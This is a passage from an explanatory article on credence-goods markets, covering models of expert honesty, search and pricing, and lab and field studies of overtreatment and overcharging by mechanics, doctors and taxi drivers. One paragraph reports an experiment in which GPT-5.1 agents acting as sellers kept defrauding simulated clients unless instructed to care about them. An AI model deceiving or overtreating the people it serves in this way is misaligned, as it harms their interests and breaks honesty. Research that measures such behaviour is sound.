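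Experts in this example stop being honest once an extra visit costs more than about 2.70. At that point the margin on the minor treatment has reached 6, its maximum, because no client will pay more than 10 for it. The margin on the major treatment can keep rising, so experts start recommending it to clients who don't need it. If visits are expensive enough, they recommend it to everyone.

Between these extremes, cheaper visits can lead to more cheating. They make all experts compete harder, but when cheating is rare, they reduce the profits from honest offers more than those from dishonest ones, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive. When cheating is common, the effect is reversed. A policy that made it slightly easier to get a second quote could therefore increase cheating, although one that made it very easy would not.

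Shoppers account for much of the difference between these results and Liu and Ma's. As their share shrinks towards zero, prices rise towards the monopoly level even if visits are cheap. When there are enough shoppers and visits are cheap, experts earn less than a monopolist would, and clients keep some of the gain. A looser form of the equal-margin principle still holds, in which individual prices vary but honest experts expect to earn the same from a minor problem as from a serious one.

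### Searching for an expert one likes

Wolinsky showed in 1993 that when prices are fixed, as they often are in medicine, honesty is impossible among identical experts if getting a second opinion takes any time or money. Clients who expect honest advice accept the first recommendation, so experts risk nothing by lying.

Liu and Moriya (2025), in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*, show how this can be avoided. As in the model with lies and refusals, experts must cure the client's problem and can hide how they did it. But in their model experts also differ in ways unrelated to honesty, such as a doctor's manner or a mechanic's opening hours. Some clients leave an expert over such differences and discover by accident that he lied to them.

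Suppose there are many experts, each charging 10 for a minor repair and 15 for a major one. A minor repair costs the expert 4 to provide. A client's match with an expert is worth between 0 and 4, with all values equally likely, and each visit costs her 0.50. If she expects honest advice, she should stay with any expert whose match is worth at least 2, because another visit would improve on a match of 2 by an average of 0.50, which only covers the cost of the visit. Half of all visits therefore end in a purchase, and half of the clients an expert sees are on their first visit.

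An honest expert who sees a client with a minor problem sells her the repair half the time, at a margin of 6, and earns 3 on average. If he calls the problem major, only a client on her first visit might believe him, since the others have already heard "minor" from another expert. Half of those first-time clients like him enough to stay. The rest leave, hear the truth from the next expert and don't come back. The lie succeeds a quarter of the time, at a margin of 11, and earns him 2.75 on average. Lying would earn him more than honesty only if the price of a major repair were above 16.

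If all experts were equally likeable, every client would be on her first visit and would stay. An expert would then earn 11 by lying and 6 by telling the truth, which is Wolinsky's result.

Better matching can make experts less honest. Suppose an online platform removes the worst matches, so that the remaining ones are worth between 1 and 4. Clients are then easier to satisfy, and 58% of them stay with any given expert instead of 50%. An expert now earns about 3.46 per client with a minor problem by telling the truth and 3.67 by lying. Liu and Moriya prove that this can happen more generally. A platform that screens experts for convenience or style reduces searching, so clients are less likely to discover a lie.

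If prices leave a large enough gain from cheating, there is also an equilibrium in which every expert calls every problem serious. Clients would believe an expert who said "minor" instead, so he would win all of them, but at a lower margin. With more experts, each starts with fewer clients and has more to gain from winning them all, so the dishonest equilibrium is harder to sustain.

Price competition makes honesty harder to sustain here, because it reduces the margin on the minor repair. If rivals drove the minor price in the example down from 10 to 8, an expert would earn only 2 by telling the truth and 2.75 by lying. To keep him honest, the price of the major repair would have to drop to 12, which is what it costs him in the example, so he would earn nothing on it. Liu and Moriya find that honesty can survive price competition if there are many experts, search costs are low and very good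 matches are rare.

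## What do experiments and field studies show?

Fraud in a credence goods market is hard to measure because its victims don't know about it. In laboratory experiments, economists decide which participants have a serious problem, so they can count every wrong treatment. In field studies, they can have testers take a car with known faults to a garage.

### Do sellers post equal margins?

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) had 936 students play 16 versions of a market. Clients were equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem, and a cure was worth 10 points to them either way. The minor treatment cost the seller 2 points and the major one 6. Sellers posted their prices in whole points, and clients decided before the diagnosis whether to trade. A client who traded had to take whatever treatment the seller chose. If a client stayed out, she and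 the seller got 1.6 points each. Participants played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four clients, and in the basic versions a computer paired them anew each round.

If clients can verify the treatment and sellers aren't liable, theory predicts prices of 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one, with a margin of 4 on each. Sellers posted prices with equal margins only about 4% of the time. They most often chose 6 and 8, which they posted 38% of the time. If the seller is honest, these prices split the gains evenly, so that seller and client get 4 points each after a minor treatment and 2 each after a major one. But the seller's margin is twice as large on the minor treatment, and 60% of clients with a serious problem received only the minor treatment.

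| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who trade | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Serious problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | – | – |
| Minor problems overtreated | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | – | 75% | – |
| Share of possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Seller's average earnings | 2.69 | 2.58 | 3.44 | 3.10 |
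| Client's average earnings | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

Verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency, although in theory it is enough to make the market fully efficient. Liability worked almost as well as predicted. In theory, a liable seller whose work the client can't verify will charge 8 for everything, the flat price that removed all the waste from the running example. The price of the major treatment was 8 in more than 80% of the trades under these conditions, and sellers usually charged it for minor treatments too.

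Without liability, clients earned less than the 1.6 points they would have got by staying out. Clients in the model know how the seller behaves, but clients in the experiment had to find out, and they learned slowly. After a treatment that worked, they traded in the next round 57% of the time, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Half of the time a client needed only the minor treatment, so she couldn't discover that her seller would have given it to her even if she had needed the major one.

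### Are sellers honest when margins are equal?

On price lists with equal margins, sellers overtreated 40% of the clients with a minor problem, compared with 5% across all lists. The 40% figure is based on few cases, since sellers posted even the most common equal-margin list, with prices of 4 and 8, only 17 times out of 704.

In *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016) had the computer set the prices. They recruited 128 new participants, half of them as sellers, and kept the costs and payoffs of the 2011 market with verifiability. They ran two versions, one of which left out the price list of 3 and 8. Where the table gives two figures, each is for one version.

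| Prices | Seller's margins | Serious problems undertreated | Minor problems overtreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 5% | 91% |
| 4 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 10% and 24% | 33% and 53% |
| 5 and 8 | 3 and 2 | 74% and 78% | 0% and 10% |
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | 88% and 77% | 8% and 0% |
| 7 and 8 | 5 and 2 | 82% and 64% | 0% and 0% |

Most sellers chose the more profitable treatment when the margins differed by even one point. Equal margins removed most of the undertreatment, but a lot of overtreatment remained, even though sellers earned nothing extra from it.

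Kerschbamer and his co-authors attribute this to what sellers think is fair. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who gives a client with a minor problem the right treatment earns 2 points while she earns 6. If he gives her the major treatment instead, they each earn 2. A seller who dislikes earning less than his client can therefore make their earnings equal without reducing his own, though this wastes 4 of her points.

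The experimenters could classify 53 of the 64 sellers by how they behaved across the different lists.

| Treatment given at equal margins | Behaviour when margins differ | Sellers |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | Still helps the client, at a cost to himself | 13 |
| The right one | Takes the higher margin | 13 |
| Always the major one | Gives up money to reduce inequality | 10 |
| Always the major one | Takes the higher margin | 3 |
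| Always the wrong one | Takes the higher margin | 3 |
| Always the minor one | Takes the higher margin | 2 |
| No consistent concern for the client | Takes the higher margin | 9 |

Only the 13 sellers in the second row, just under a quarter of the total, behaved as Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey assumes.

This evidence fits poorly with a theory that relies on the seller's indifference. Equal margins made these sellers indifferent about money, but many still preferred one treatment to the other, and they disagreed about which. In the running example, clients will pay 18 for the major treatment only if sellers overtreat at most 37.5% of minor problems. If sellers overtreated 40%, as in the 2011 experiment, the treatment would be worth only 17.69 to a client who heard "major", and she would refuse it. The client cares only about how often sellers as a group mislead her, so each seller need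 not be indifferent. But nothing ensures that a mixed population of sellers will mislead her at the rate the theory requires.

One result fits the theory better. At prices of 5 and 8, a seller who gives the right treatment for a serious problem gives up 1 point to save the client 7. To do this, he must give her interests at least a seventh of the weight he gives his own. The 13 sellers in the first row showed at least this much concern, which is far more than the 1% that was enough to keep advice informative in the earlier example based on Barton's paper.

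Envy is also less of a problem at the prices a monopolist would choose. At prices of 6 and 10, the seller and the client each gain 4 when he treats a minor problem correctly, so he has no inequality to correct. In the running example, he already earns more than the client gains, because he makes 6 and she pays the full value of her minor treatment. Rates of overtreatment at prices of 4 and 8 may therefore be a poor guide to how a monopolist would behave at the prices he would choose. Dulleck and his co-authors found considerable overtreatment under all the equal-margin price lists that sellers posted, but their evidence came from very few cases.

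### Will clients accept an offer that leaves them nothing?

People often refuse offers as poor as those in a client-worst equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services* (Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel, 2026) cites a review of 37 ultimatum studies in which proposers offered about 40% on average and responders still rejected about 16% of offers.

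Their own experiment, reported in a May 2026 paper, applies this idea to expert advice. The seller examines the client, recommends a basic or a sophisticated solution and quotes a price, and she accepts or refuses. He always recognizes a serious problem but sometimes mistakes a mild one for a serious one. He has to cure her, but when her problem is mild she can't tell which solution he used, so he can quote a high price for the cheap, basic solution.

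About 60% of sellers exaggerated when they saw a mild problem, and only 5.45% never lied. Clients accepted roughly 80% of the high-price offers and were more likely to refuse when the price was higher. On average, clients gained whichever solution the seller recommended.

The result suggests that a seller who charges the full value of his treatment would lose more customers than the model allows for, and that the most he can really earn is somewhat below the quasiconcave envelope. Because these sellers were also liable for a cure, the result doesn't show that the right to refuse protects clients by itself. Clients in the 2011 market gained from trading under liability even though they had to accept whatever treatment they got.

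### Does it help the client to know more?

Schneider, Meub and Bizer (2016), in *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services: Experimental Evidence*, tested what happens when clients arrive with some idea of how serious their problem is. They adapted Hyndman and Ozerturk's model and ran the experiment with 276 participants at the University of Göttingen. The seller had to cure the problem and the client could verify the treatment, so the seller could cheat only by overtreating her. She could accept or refuse his recommendation.

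The experimenters fixed the prices at 5 and 8, which gave sellers margins of 2 and 4. A cure was worth 10 points. A client who refused got 4 points if her problem was minor and 1.6 if it was serious, while the seller got 1. Some clients knew only that the two problems were equally likely. Others received a good signal, which meant a 20% chance of a serious problem, or a bad one, which meant an 80% chance. The seller could see the signal in one version but not in another.

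| | Predicted overtreatment of minor problems | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 20% | 59% |
| Good signal, seller sees it | 5% | 31% |
| Bad signal, seller sees it | 80% | 80% |
| Signal hidden from the seller | 5% | 57% |

Sellers who saw the signals cheated worried clients far more often than reassured ones, as Hyndman and Ozerturk's reasoning implies. Hiding the signals did not make sellers more honest, although in theory it should have made them almost completely honest. Sellers treated clients with hidden signals much like clients with no signals.

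Without a signal, clients accepted only 29% of recommendations for the expensive treatment. This is close to the one third that Schneider, Meub and Bizer's own formula predicts, although they give the prediction as 50% and call the observed rate lower than predicted. When sellers overtreat 59% of minor problems, a client who is told she needs the expensive treatment gets about 2.5 points on average if she refuses and only 2 if she accepts. Sellers didn't gain from lying. With an acceptance rate of 29%, an unnecessary recommendation earned them about 1.9 points on average, while an honest one would have earned them 2 from any client who accepted it, as nearly all did.

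Information made the market more efficient. Clients left 70% of serious problems untreated when they had no signal, 40% when they had one the seller could see, and 44% when they had one he couldn't see. Clients with a bad signal were much more willing to accept the expensive treatment, and many of them needed it. Sellers got most of the benefit, because each acceptance raised their earnings from 1 to 4.

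High-risk clients earned less than clients who had no signal, and Schneider, Meub and Bizer conclude that information leaves them worse off. But clients with a bad signal had a serious problem 80% of the time instead of 50%, so they would have earned less even without the signal. The cheating rates are better evidence that a client shouldn't tell the seller she is worried, at least when she can't influence the price. In Hyndman and Ozerturk's version with rough signals, the seller was honest because he charged the full value of the treatment. In the experiment that would have been 8.40, but the price was fixed at 8, which allowed the seller to lie.

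### Does price competition help?

Competition helped clients in the 2011 experiment, mainly by making treatment cheaper. In the market with verifiability, letting clients choose among four sellers raised trade from 50% to 88% and clients' average earnings from 1.06 to 2.18. Undertreatment fell from 60% to 53%, not a significant change. With liability, clients' earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56, and sellers competed so hard that they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

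Clients also showed some understanding of margins. Among those who traded, 68% chose a seller with the lowest price for the major treatment when they couldn't verify which treatment they received, compared with 52% when they could. The lower share makes sense because a very low price for that treatment gives the seller a reason to undertreat.

In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) compared price competition with fixed prices in a market without verifiability or liability. Their 320 participants played with the costs and payoffs of the 2011 experiment, and clients could recognize sellers from earlier rounds. Some clients knew only how each seller had treated them, while others saw every client's history. For the first nine rounds, the fixed prices were 4 and 8.

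| First nine rounds | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices, own history | 31% | 71% | 70% |
| Fixed prices, everyone's history | 24% | 41% | 84% |
| Competition, own history | 58% | 78% | 59% |
| Competition, everyone's history | 63% | 87% | 63% |

Under competition, sellers could make up for a bad reputation by cutting their prices. The average price of the major treatment was 7.30 before a seller first undertreated someone and 6.04 afterwards, and clients often came back to him. Since the treatment cost him 6, he then earned almost nothing by providing it. With fixed prices, he could win back a client only by treating her well, and undertreatment was about half as common. It was about as common when the prices were fixed at 3 and 7 instead, so the result doesn't depend on a large margin.

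Public histories seemed to reduce fraud when prices were fixed, but not under competition. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The efficiency figures combine sellers' and clients' earnings. Clients paid a little over 5 points on average under competition, so lower prices may have partly compensated them for bad treatment.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the human sellers and clients in the competitive market from the 2011 experiment. When they played only once, trade mostly collapsed unless sellers were liable or had instructions to care about everyone's total earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients entered the market, but fraud persisted unless sellers had instructions to care about others.

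The software clients responded to price levels and ignored margins, so they didn't detect when low prices gave the seller a reason to cheat. Verifiability again brought no improvement. Sellers instructed to dislike inequality overtreated much more and almost never undertreated, which resembles the third row of the table of human sellers. These results come from a single model and show how strongly its behaviour as a seller depends on the goal its user sets.

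### Do sellers treat clients differently in real markets?

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Athens. According to Schneider, Meub and Bizer's summary, drivers were significantly more likely to overtreat and overcharge passengers from elsewhere than local ones. Overtreatment here means taking an unnecessarily long route, and overcharging means inflating the bill for the distance driven. Neither is open price discrimination, since the driver doesn't quote the stranger a higher fare. The pattern is closer to Fong's theory of selective cheating, although the passengers here differed in what they seemed to know.

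In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2017) found discriminatory pricing by garages. Callers asked for quotes on the same repair but gave different impressions of how much they knew. Garages quoted higher prices to callers who mentioned a higher expected price. Women got higher quotes than men when callers seemed not to know the usual price, but not when callers named an expected price. The study can't show overtreatment or overcharging, because callers specified the repair and no garage did any work.

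Neither study contradicts Hu and Lei's result on personalized prices, because these passengers and callers seemed different to the seller from the start, just as the drivers and ordinary clients did in the earlier example.

In a study published in 2012, the economist Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to garages. According to Mimra and colleagues, he found widespread overtreatment and undertreatment. He told some mechanics that he lived nearby and wanted a regular garage, and others that he was about to move away, but he found no evidence that the prospect of repeat business made them more honest. Dulleck and colleagues note that an earlier version of the study also reported bills for parts and labour that garages had not provided.

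Medicine offers evidence on how sellers behave when someone else sets unequal margins. Dulleck and his co-authors cite American studies in which the share of births by caesarean section rose with the difference in fees between a caesarean and a normal delivery. In Japan, where many doctors both prescribe and sell drugs, markups influenced which drugs they prescribed, even after controlling for the patient's health. These studies support the prediction that sellers favour the treatment with the higher margin. But insurers often pay much of the bill, so patients have less reason to refuse treatment than the clients in the model.

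A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. This may be because people who know less are overtreated, though doctors may also be less keen on surgery.

### How close do the experiments come to the model?

None of these experiments combines posted prices, unverifiable advice and a client who is free to buy any treatment on the list, and apparently no other experiment does. In the 2011 market and the experiments that copied it, clients committed themselves before the diagnosis, so sellers chose the treatment directly instead of giving advice. These experiments show whether sellers provide the right treatment when margins are equal, but not whether clients would believe a seller who recommended it.

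Clients in the Göttingen experiment heard a recommendation, but the experimenters set the prices. Vranceanu and co-authors let sellers set prices, but only after the diagnosis. Neither study let clients choose a treatment that the seller had not recommended. A test of Hu and Lei's main theorem would require comparing a posted price list with individual quotes in otherwise identical markets, and none of these experiments did that.

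Most of the designs also weaken the seller's power to persuade. In the 2011 market, sellers could not speak to clients. Even if they could have, frightening a client would not have raised the value of the major treatment, because a cure was worth the same whatever was wrong, unlike in the running example. Prices were also in whole points, so the smallest possible departure from equal margins was one point, half of the seller's margin at prices of 4 and 8. These experiments therefore can't show whether sellers would still give honest advice if margins differed by a few cents.
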